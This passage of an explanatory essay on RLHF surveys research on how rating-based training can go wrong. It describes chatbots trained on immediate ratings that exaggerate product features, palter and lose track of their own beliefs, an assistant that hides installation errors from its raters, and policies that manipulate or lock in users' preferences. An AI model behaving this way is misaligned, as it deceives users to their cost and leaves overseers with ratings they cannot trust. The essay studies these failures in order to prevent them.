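| Optimal advantage | −0.4 | 0 | 60% |

The table also shows why single-reply comparisons can't determine γ under the usual model. A segment's discounted partial return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, summed to the end of the segment. For a one-reply segment, this is just r₀, which doesn't depend on γ. Raters would therefore prefer the guess 60 percent of the time, however much the user cared about the next turn. But asking becomes the better reply when γ exceeds 0.5, and collecting more single-reply comparisons wouldn't help the developer learn whether the user's γ is above or below that threshold.

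Under the regret model, preferences still depend on γ because V\* and Q\* include future rewards. The difference between the two advantages in the example is 0.8γ − 0.4, so the majority preference switches at γ = 0.5, which is also where the better reply changes. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that, given unlimited regret-based comparisons covering every possible pair of segments, a learner can recover the set of best policies without being told γ. Comparisons based on partial return don't guarantee this.

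### When greedy choice is optimal

Suppose each reply's rating equals its optimal advantage, A\*(s,a). Knox and colleagues give a short proof for greedy choice.

1. In every state, the best reply has A\* = 0 and all others have A\* below 0.
2. Treat A\* as the reward. No series of replies can collect more than 0 in total, because no single reply earns more than 0.
3. Choosing the best reply every time collects exactly 0. The highest possible future reward from any state is therefore 0.
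4. So Q(s,a) = A\*(s,a) + γ × 0 = A\*(s,a), whatever the value of γ in the algorithm.

The reply with the highest rating therefore also has the highest total. It is also optimal for the original utilities, because A\* is Q\* minus an amount that is the same for every reply in that state. In the example, a model that greedily maximizes the optimal advantage correctly asks, whereas one that greedily maximizes immediate utility guesses, and the user loses the 0.4 per request calculated earlier.

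In both cases, the developer's software fits a function g so that the difference in g between two replies predicts which one people prefer, then trains the policy to produce replies with high g. Ignoring later turns is a mistake if people compare immediate utility, since g then estimates u, but correct if they compare regret, since g then estimates A\*. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why RLHF has produced such capable chatbots even though ignoring later turns looks wrong for dialogue.

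That explanation is possible, but the success of RLHF is weak evidence for it. Many requests finish in one turn, and for many others the candidate replies have much the same effect on what happens later. In both cases, immediate utility and optimal advantage rank the replies in the same order, so training works whichever one people use to rate them. The rankings differ for replies such as clarifying questions, where annotators and users have tended to favour the direct answer.

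### What people compared in a delivery game

In 2022, Knox and colleagues directly studied how people form preferences by recruiting participants online to judge the driving of a delivery van in a game played on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50 dollars and ended the trip, and each cell of road cost one or two dollars, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

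They used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model predicted the preferences, where lower is better. The loss can be converted to the typical probability that a model gave to the response people chose.

| Model of preference | Loss | Typical probability of the actual response |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50–50 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. A second analysis shows more clearly that people considered something beyond the reward in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

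The researchers also trained driving policies on the preferences. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with between 18 and 90. Part of the data came from a second round of collection, added only to help the partial return model, which had done worse than random driving without that data.

The result may not carry over to chat, because annotators may not consider a future they can't see. Knox and colleagues deliberately made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to work out, so participants were not perfect judges. But they could see the whole map, knew what everything cost, and could predict where the van would go. A chat annotator sees a transcript and has to imagine the user's next message, the model's answer to it, and what the user will do afterwards.

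### Errors in the learned advantage

The proof above also assumes that g equals A\* exactly. A reward model learned from finite data will contain errors, and some of them matter only if the algorithm optimises over more than one turn. In 2024, Knox and colleagues studied such errors in small grid worlds, using artificial preferences generated by the regret model. They learned an estimate of A\* from the preferences and derived two policies from it. One policy chose the action with the highest estimate in each state. The other treated the estimate as an ordinary reward and maximised its sum over the whole task.

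Summing the step values often failed badly in tasks that could end at different times. Preferences depend only on differences, so adding the same constant to every step's value doesn't change comparisons between equally long segments, and the constant can't be determined from the data. Greedy choice isn't affected, because it compares actions within one state. But a policy that maximises a sum adds the constant at every step, so it may gain or lose by prolonging the task.

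An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a chatbot. At the end of a helpful conversation, the best reply is a short farewell, which has an optimal advantage of 0. Another round of pleasantries has an optimal advantage of −0.05. Suppose the reward model has learned values that are both 0.1 too high, so it gives the farewell 0.1 and the pleasantries 0.05.

- Greedy choice compares 0.1 with 0.05 and says goodbye.
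- An algorithm that sums rewards gets 0.1 for saying goodbye now, but 1.1 for twenty rounds of pleasantries followed by a farewell.

If the constant is −0.1 instead, the bias favors stopping too soon. A conversation that needs five more good replies would total −0.5. Ending it immediately, which has a true advantage of −0.25, would score higher, at −0.35.

Knox and colleagues found biases in both directions in the grid worlds. They looked at loops, which are routes that bring the agent back to where it started. If any loop has a positive total under the learned reward, a policy that maximises the sum will never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will always finish, even when carrying on would be better. Greedy choice and summing performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which did better in 73 of those, and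 both were close to optimal in the other two.

The researchers partly fixed this problem by including segments that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each further step. These segments give the learner a fixed reference point and move the estimated value of the best action in each state towards zero. This greatly improved the policies that summed the learned reward, but some bias remained. When the researchers shifted the estimates so that the best action in every state had a value of exactly zero, the two methods performed equally well in all 90 grid worlds tested.

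If raters do compare regret, developers can't extend the algorithm's horizon just by raising γ and keeping the same reward model. The reward model would be an estimate of A\*, and its errors would accumulate from turn to turn. Knox and colleagues point out that learning a true reward for longer conversations from such ratings would require a different algorithm, and that existing versions of it may need substantial changes to handle language.

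### When the model follows up badly

The optimal advantage compares a reply with the best available reply, assuming that the best replies will follow. The model in training may not give them. If it uses the user's explanation correctly only 60 percent of the time, the later part of asking's value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and asking is worth 0.4 in total. Guessing is still worth 0.6, so it is now the better reply.

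A rater who assumes the model will follow up well still prefers the question. The table compares three raters, and its last two columns give the average utility users lose if the model follows each rater's preference.

| What the rater scores | Guess | Ask | Greedy choice | Loss if the model is right 90% of the time | Loss if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present turn only | 0.6 | 0.2 | Guess | 0.4 | 0 |
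| The total, assuming 90% | 0.6 | 1.0 | Ask | 0 | 0.2 |
| The total, assuming 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Guess | 0.4 | 0 |

With the weaker model, the rater who ignores the future makes the right choice by accident, and the rater who looks ahead makes the wrong one.

Whether the optimistic rater is mistaken depends on what training can achieve. If the model can never do better than 60 percent, guessing is the best achievable policy, and the correct optimal advantage of asking is −0.2. If training can raise the figure to 90 percent, rating the question highly is right for the eventual model, but users lose 0.2 per request until the model reaches 90 percent.

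Rating the model as it currently is also has a drawback. A rater who knows about the 60 percent will favour guessing, and a model that learns to guess will have few conversations in which a user answers its question. If developers train it mainly on its own conversations, it then gets little practice at using such answers and may never reach 90 percent. COACH can stop at this kind of local optimum, where asking more often doesn't help until the model uses the answers better, and using them better helps little while the model rarely asks.

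Greedy training on ratings therefore serves users well only if raters know a lot. In the example, they must know how likely each meaning of the request is, how users will respond to a clarifying question, how well the model will use that response, and how much the final answer matters to the user. A paid annotator reading a transcript knows little of this. Users know better what they want, but they can learn how well the model follows up only by using it for some time. Even a rater who considers all of these things may rely on a false belief that the reply created.

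Developers could give annotators some of the missing information. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training and the design of the rating screen influence which one they judge. A developer could ask annotators which reply would leave the user better off by the end of the conversation, and show them how often the current model answers correctly after a clarifying question. Developers would need to update this figure with each version of the model, because comparisons made when the model answered correctly 60 percent of the time would still favour guessing after it had reached 90 percent.

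## Ratings that depend on the user's forecast

A rater who looks ahead has to estimate what will happen, and the reply itself is often their main evidence. Take the guess-or-ask example with γ = 1. The guess is worth 0.6 on the present turn, then gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. A user who believes it is right with probability p expects the later part to be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and so values the guess at:

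0.6 + (2p − 1) = 2p − 0.4

Asking is worth 1.0, so the guess looks better when p is above 0.7. The true probability is 0.5.

| User's belief that the guess is right | Guess, as the user values it | Guess, true average | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A confident answer that never mentions a second meaning could easily push a user's belief above 0.7. The calculation applies to requests where the user won't notice the mistake for a while, such as a tax question whose answer depends on a detail the model didn't ask for. Someone who asked about football would notice right away if the answer was about the wrong sport.

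For γ between 0.5 and 1, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.2/γ. A user who gives the next turn more weight needs a more inflated belief before preferring the guess, but the threshold never exceeds 0.7.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues built their model around this kind of error. They separate an interaction phase, in which the user talks to the chatbot, from an acting phase, in which the user makes decisions and experiences the results. Utility counts only the acting phase. If the conversation ends at step k and the outcomes take up to N more steps to arrive, the user's utility is:

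U = Σ γᵗ r(wₜ, hₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here w is the state of the world, h is what the user does, and r is a reward that depends on the user's preferences. This definition leaves out the conversation itself, which suits a shopping assistant better than a chatbot that people use for company.

Let z be the user's internal state, including their beliefs, when the conversation ends, and let EU(w, z) be the utility to expect if the acting phase begins with the world in state w and the user in state z. Foresight value and hindsight value both average this quantity, but over different possibilities for w:

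- Foresight value averages EU(w, z) over the states the user believes possible, weighted by how likely the user thinks they are.
- Hindsight value averages EU(w, z) over the states that a simulator of the world considers possible. Liang and colleagues call the simulator a world model, and they use a language model for it.

A reply can raise the first without raising the second as follows.

1. The reply changes z. A shopper who reads that a television has 8K resolution now believes it does.
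2. The reply doesn't change w. The television has the same screen as before.
3. The shopper forecasts from their own beliefs, so the more optimistic belief leads to a higher rating.
4. The shopper also acts on those beliefs. If they buy a television that lacks 8K, hindsight value falls while the rating rises.

Suppose buying a suitable television is worth 1 to a shopper, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shopper buys the television if they think it is more likely than not to be suitable. Suppose also that the simulator is accurate. The numbers in this table are invented.

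| True chance it is suitable | Reply | Shopper's belief | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Accurate | 0.3 | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Exaggerated | 0.9 | Buys | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | Accurate | 0.9 | Buys | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The exaggeration would get the same immediate rating as the accurate recommendation of a good television. For the first television, exaggerating would get a higher rating than telling the truth.

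Hindsight value still depends on the reply, because z determines what the shopper buys. A persuasive reply has a high hindsight value if it leads people to buy things that turn out to suit them.

### Why the simulator must ignore the reply

Liang and colleagues turn this into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. The world model then generates a likely outcome, and the rater judges the conversation only after seeing that outcome. Simulating outcomes avoids both waiting for real ones and exposing people to harmful ones.

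The simulated outcome has to come from information that the reply can't alter. When the simulator is a language model, developers can prompt it with only the user's decision and the facts about the world, leaving out the conversation. If they included the conversation, and the simulator accepted the chatbot's claim that the first television was 90 percent likely to be suitable, the exaggeration would earn 0.8 again. The rater would have the same false belief as before, and the simulated outcome would seem to confirm it.

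An independent simulator can also be wrong. If it estimates a 40 percent chance that the first television is suitable when the true chance is 30 percent, the purchase scores −0.2, and training still favours the accurate reply, which scores 0. If it estimates 60 percent, the purchase scores 0.2, and training favours the exaggeration. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort a simulator whose errors are independent of its replies. That is correct, because a reply cannot improve its own simulated outcome, but the chatbot can still learn to steer people towards products that the simulator overrates. The simulator therefore needs to be accurate as well as independent.

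In the guess-or-ask example, showing users the outcomes would bring the average ratings back to 0.6 for guesses and 1.0 for questions. In pairwise comparisons, a rater who always picks the higher total would still favour guessing. Because the logistic rule accounts for the size of the difference, a rater who follows it would prefer the question about 58 percent of the time.

### How much simulation is enough

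Liang and colleagues also prove two results about N, the number of steps that the rater sees after the conversation. Lemma 1 compares two chatbot policies. Let ΔU be the difference in their expected utility when counting never stops, and ΔU_N the difference when counting stops after N steps. If each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, then:

|ΔU_N − ΔU| ≤ γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

At each omitted step, the two policies' rewards can differ by at most r_max − r_min. The right-hand side is the discounted sum of these maximum differences from step N + 1 onward.

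Theorem 1 applies the same bound to a rater's choice between two outcomes. Let D be the true difference in total reward and e_N the bound from the lemma. If the rater follows the logistic rule, the probability of preferring the first outcome lies between:

logistic(β(D − e_N)) and logistic(β(D + e_N))

The number β measures how consistently the rater picks the better outcome. With enough steps, the preferences come as close as desired to those of a rater who sees the whole future.

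For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 20 × 0.9ᴺ⁺¹. The last column below is for the case where β = 1 and the first outcome is better by D = 1, so a rater who saw everything would prefer the first outcome 73 percent of the time.

| Steps shown, N | Error bound | Possible chance of preferring the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0% to 100% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.5% to 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 71% to 75% |

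At N = 0 the bound is almost useless, since two totals can never differ by more than 20. In this case, 28 steps guarantee that the omitted part can't reverse the ranking. The number of steps required grows quickly with γ. At γ = 0.99, the bound after 50 steps is still about 120, and reducing it to 0.09 takes about 760 steps. These are worst cases. One step may be enough for a shopper who opens the box on the first day.

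The lemma and the theorem bound the error from stopping early, but they do not model a manipulated belief, because neither formula includes the user's beliefs or the simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0. In the theorem, however, a rater with N = 0 judges the first step correctly and ignores everything after it, whereas the misled shopper predicts the later steps wrongly. The two results therefore support a longer horizon for the rater, while the case against forecasts that the chatbot can influence depends on the definitions and the experiments.

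### Three simulated advice services

The experiments covered online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. In each scenario, a user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had a table that listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified, but the user had to ask the chatbot about them. For example, a shopper might want the cheapest television with 8K resolution.

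Liang and colleagues defined utility as 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed to meet the requirement. Otherwise, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would get a utility of about 0.77.

During training, Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, simulated the customers who gave the ratings. It made the purchase and compared the service of two shops, and it also served as the world model. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each setting and used another 1,200 scenarios for testing. They trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots.

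The researchers used two main training algorithms. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the chatbot writes new replies during training and a reward model scores them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. Most of the hindsight training used "partial hindsight", in which the rater learned how the purchase turned out but not what the other options were like.

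The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | What the rater saw | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Conversation and outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Conversation and outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, utility fell during training as satisfaction rose. Only an unsuitable purchase can score below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, which was worse for them than buying nothing. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when trained to recommend restaurants and courses.

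Under the rating instructions, the top score was for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", but the simulated customers could not check whether the information was accurate.

Hindsight training improved utility but lowered satisfaction. On the original five-point scale, the PPO satisfaction scores correspond to about 4.9 with immediate ratings and 3.8 with hindsight. A company that judged its chatbot by satisfaction alone would choose the version trained on immediate ratings, which left customers worse off.

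Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker simulator, replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. Utility after PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above −0.71. The simulator therefore didn't have to be very accurate in this setting, where it mainly had to predict whether a product had a listed feature.

Training on shopping alone also affected unrelated tests, though immediate ratings did much less harm there than in shopping. On questions that test whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and was 0.58 after hindsight training. On a broader set of tests for made-up content, training on immediate ratings barely changed the average (0.44 to 0.43), while hindsight training raised it to 0.50.

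Because simulated customers produced the training data, the researchers checked them against real ones. For each of ten scenarios, 30 people dealt with two shops' chatbots and chose the shop they preferred. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A simulator that agreed with the majority only 75 percent of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts.

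### A study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested whether real people would be misled too. They recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person received one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement such as 8K resolution. Half the participants used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained by DPO on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on partial hindsight.

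Participants could ask about the required feature, ask about prices or go straight to deciding whether to buy. After deciding, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
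|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differed by 0.05, far too little to distinguish from chance with 100 people in each group. The hindsight-trained chatbot did much better on the other three measures, with p-values of 0.00005 or less. The two chatbots would have seemed equally good if judged only by immediate ratings.

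The researchers also tested whether individual ratings predicted utility. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher utility from it (p = 0.0005), but there was no significant correlation for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). Immediate ratings may therefore be a useful surrogate for utility with one model and of little use with another, especially if developers trained the second model to earn such ratings.

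The second rating doesn't depend on the simulated customer, because it followed a real disclosure to a real person. But the purchase was imaginary, so participants didn't choose the requirement, spend their own money or live with the product, and most finished in about five minutes. The researchers also wrote the chatbots' answers in advance, so the 100 people in each group saw answers from only ten scenarios. The study measures people's reactions to those answers more precisely than it measures how the two chatbots behave in general.

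The utility measure is also artificial. An unsuitable product scores −1 whether it cost $500 or $1,800, and whether or not the buyer can return it. A different penalty could change the measured harm, but it wouldn't explain why people's own ratings fell by more than a point when they learned what they had bought.

Liang and colleagues published the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but the two chatbots they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. A more capable model might exaggerate less, or do so more convincingly, and experiments on these two can't show which. Shopping outcomes are also easy to simulate, because a product either has the required feature or doesn't, while the outcomes of advice about a career or a marriage can't be looked up this way. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate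 when consequences unfold over many stages, and that the same outcome can suit one user and not another.

Partial hindsight also failed in one of Liang and colleagues' examples. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, at $950 and $770, and the table didn't specify whether a third did. The hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that only the $950 machine met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain, but utility was only 0.81 because the cheapest known match was the $770 machine. The customer would also need to see the alternatives to discover the mistake. Liang and colleagues call this "oracle hindsight", and it brought satisfaction and utility closer together in their simulations. Outside a simulation, people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen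 differently.

### When claims stop tracking the facts

A chatbot that misleads customers might have become worse at reading its product table, or it might still read the table correctly and report something else. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these happened with the chatbots from the earlier study. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard to their truth.

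They took the cheapest product in each of the 1,200 test scenarios and made three versions of its entry in the table. One version listed the feature the customer wanted as present, another listed it as absent, and the third left it out. They then recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature.

| What the chatbot's table listed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training on immediate ratings |
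|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Customers could learn less from a positive claim after training. The three versions were equally common, so before training about 73 percent of positive claims (87.5 out of 120.2) were about products that the table listed as having the feature. After training, 39 percent were (97.8 out of 250.2), little better than the 33 percent a customer would get by picking a version at random.

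To find out what the chatbot had registered, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the product and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. They then calculated a "bullshit index":

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if there is no correlation. A chatbot that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Training on immediate ratings raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had mainly become less committed to reporting what it believed about the products, rather than confused about them. Answers to multiple-choice questions are an indirect measure of belief, but on this evidence, giving the chatbot better product information would not have solved the problem.

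Some misleading replies contained no false statements. For example, an investment adviser may truthfully mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. The researchers used another language model to label four kinds of misleading language in the shopping conversations, then estimated how much utility customers lost when each kind was present, holding the other three fixed.

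| Kind of language | Change in utility before training | Change in utility after training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Vague qualifiers | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

After training, paltering was the most harmful of the four, and it harmed users nearly as much as buying an unsuitable product instead of nothing. Checking whether each sentence is true would miss it. However, the estimates are correlations, and the labels are uncertain. Human judges agreed with each other only slightly about which replies should get each label, although the labelling model matched the majority of judges 70 to 90 percent of the time.

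Paltering rose by 57.8 percent in the shopping scenarios, but only by 7.9 percent in a test with 100 different assistant roles and by 4.1 percent in a test of political questions. Because the researchers trained the chatbots on shopping, the comparison can't show how much a chatbot trained on general conversations would palter. *Machine Bullshit* is a follow-up rather than an independent replication, because the two studies share four researchers, the trained chatbots and the shopping scenarios.

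### When the rater can't see what the model did

A rater can also misjudge a reply because part of the model's work was hidden. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. The user sees a log of the results, but the assistant can suppress error messages. If an installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried to install the software.

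A user's rating of an empty log depends on what they believe happened. As an illustration, suppose skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −1.5 because it is harder to repair. A user who gives probability q to a hidden failure, and otherwise assumes the installation was skipped, values an empty log at −1.5q. This is better than a visible error whenever q is below two thirds, so training on ratings from a user who isn't suspicious enough teaches the assistant to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version of the example, and the policies they trained with simulated raters switched behaviour exactly where they predicted.

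Their general result does model the rater's beliefs. Let J be the average true return of a policy and J_obs its average return as raters estimate it from what they can see. Raters overestimate some episodes and underestimate others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, counting zero for episodes where the error goes the other way, then:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If training finds the policy with the highest J_obs, and that policy has a lower J than the best policy, then its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger than the best policy's. It must therefore increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call increasing overestimation "deceptive inflation", because the policy looks better by misleading the rater. They call reducing underestimation "overjustification", because the policy sacrifices real value to make its good work visible. They compare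 overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving that last week's work was thorough, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues' theorem is about events that have already happened, and its formal version assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. But the equation uses only a true value and a believed one, so it also holds if J_obs is the average foresight value. A chatbot that raises foresight value while lowering utility must therefore make users more overoptimistic or less overpessimistic. The theorems in *RLHS* don't include this result.

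Showing the rater the complete log would solve the installation problem, but it would not help the shopper, who has read the whole conversation and is still wrong about the television. Lang and colleagues also assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, and they set aside cases where the model tells people how things turned out. In the shop, however, the chatbot is the shopper's main source of information about the products.

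If developers knew exactly what raters believed after each observation, they could try to correct the ratings. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulated examples. In three, the correction led to the best policy, which ordinary RLHF had not found. In the fourth, the correct reward remained uncertain even with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Comparing logs therefore could not show how much the user minded the hiding.

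The gap between J_obs and J disappears if raters know the model's policy exactly and reason perfectly about what it implies. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but people can get closer to it with experience. A customer who knew that only 39 percent of the trained chatbot's positive claims were well founded, and who treated the rest as false, would expect a utility of about −0.22 from buying and would leave the shop. Exaggeration would then no longer get the chatbot a better rating. Someone who asks a chatbot for restaurant recommendations every week, and finds out the same evening whether they were good, could plausibly learn this. Someone who buys a television every few years is much less likely to. The participants in the 200-person study had no chance to learn because each used the chatbot only once.

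## Replies that change the user

A reply can change what a user wants as well as what they believe. A shopper who believes a false claim about a television still wants the same thing as before, so they can discover the mistake by opening the box. But someone who came to a chatbot for honest advice may, after weeks of reassurance, want only reassurance and judge replies by that new standard. Anyone adding up this user's utility has to decide whether to use the original standard or the new one.

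### A reward function that moves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover replies that change the user. Its dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a cognitive state, θ, which includes everything about a person that affects how they evaluate a reply, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

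The transition rule allows a reply to change θ, and therefore the reward function the user will apply to later replies. Because each θ has its own reward function, any version of the user can score any step, including those where the user has a different frame of mind. A person can therefore disapprove now of a future in which a chatbot has manipulated them and they are happy about it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that including the user's mind in the ordinary state, alongside the transcript, and using a single reward function either leaves the standard undecided or implicitly picks one, because the natural reading is that the user at each moment scores that moment's reply. They also prove that once someone has chosen a rule for scoring whole conversations, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it by keeping the full history in its state. The difficulty is therefore in choosing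 the rule, not in the mathematics of optimisation.

### Three turns, three standards

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. The chatbot can give a candid reply that points out the user was partly at fault, or a soothing reply that takes the user's side. The numbers in this example are invented, and γ = 1.

A candid reply scores 0.5 whichever version of the user rates it. The first soothing reply scores 0.8 because even the user's initial self welcomes some comfort, but it makes the user dependent on reassurance. The user then rates each later soothing reply 1.0, while the initial self would rate them −0.2 because reassurance keeps replacing advice. The final self would rate all three soothing replies 1.0.

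| Who scores the replies | Three soothing replies | Soothing total | Candid total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self at each moment | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| The initial self | 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| The final self | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The soothing replies score higher on live ratings, 2.8 to 1.5, but the candid ones score higher by the standards of the user's initial self, 1.5 to 0.4. Changing the training algorithm's horizon doesn't resolve this conflict, because the soothing reply gets the higher live rating on every turn and so scores higher at any discount factor. Hindsight doesn't resolve it either, because by the time developers could show the user how the three turns had ended, the user would be dependent and satisfied.

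By the initial self's standard, which replies are better does depend on the discount factor γ. Compared with candor, soothing gains 0.3 on the first turn and loses 0.7 on each of the next two. The candid replies are therefore better when 0.7(γ + γ²) exceeds 0.3, that is, when γ is above about 0.32.

### What each self gets wrong

Letting the self at each moment judge that moment is intuitive, since that is the person living through it. The objective is:

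Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

A policy trained to maximise the sum of the scores a user gives at each step can raise that total by changing the user into someone who gives higher scores. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to this kind of training when developers train them to maximise clicks over a long session. In their example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he scores the content at 100. Over two steps, converting him gives a total of −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that maximises the total over three or more steps converts him.

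Scoring every step by the user's initial preferences, R_θ₀, can reward a chatbot for keeping the user from changing, even though it seems to remove the reason to change anyone. A developer does roughly this by learning a reward model once and then training a chatbot against it on long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues call the problem lock-in and give the example of Charlie, who starts therapy with a chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences, the highest-scoring policy would keep him one, and would convert him again if he lost interest. Updating the reward model wouldn't necessarily change this, because he would express the same preferences at each update.

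The initial self's standard can also lead a policy to change the user, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10, but a policy that serves his initial ambition keeps encouraging him to write.

Something similar happens in the quarrel if the chatbot can mix its replies. The initial self then rates one soothing reply and two candid ones highest, at 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.8. One soothing reply is enough to make the user dependent, but the total leaves out the dependence itself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function in their formalism can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. If the initial self would give up more than 0.3 to avoid becoming dependent, three candid replies would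 be the better plan.

The final self has more experience, and people's judgements often improve with time. But if only the final self's opinion counts, a policy succeeds whenever the user ends up satisfied, however it produced that satisfaction. Bob's system then needs only one step, rather than three, to make conversion worthwhile, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100.

Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF close to this objective, though not identical to it, because a rater judges a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The resemblance is weaker for paid annotators than for users, since an annotator's change of mind may last no longer than the task.

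They compare five other objectives. The last column below shows how each applies to the quarrel, assuming candid replies leave the user as they would have been without the chatbot.

| Objective | Whose standard counts | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | The present self, one turn at a time | Three soothing replies |
| Natural shifts | The selves the user would have had without the chatbot | One soothing reply, two candid |
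| Constrained | The present self, but the policy may not alter how the user develops | Three candid replies |
| Privileged | One self that someone has declared correct | Depends on which self |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self | Depends on the value of having no chatbot |

The constrained objective avoids dependence here, but it would also stop a therapy chatbot from helping Charlie to think differently. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only option it allows is to do nothing.

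ParetoUD is their own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires every possible self to consider the policy at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ

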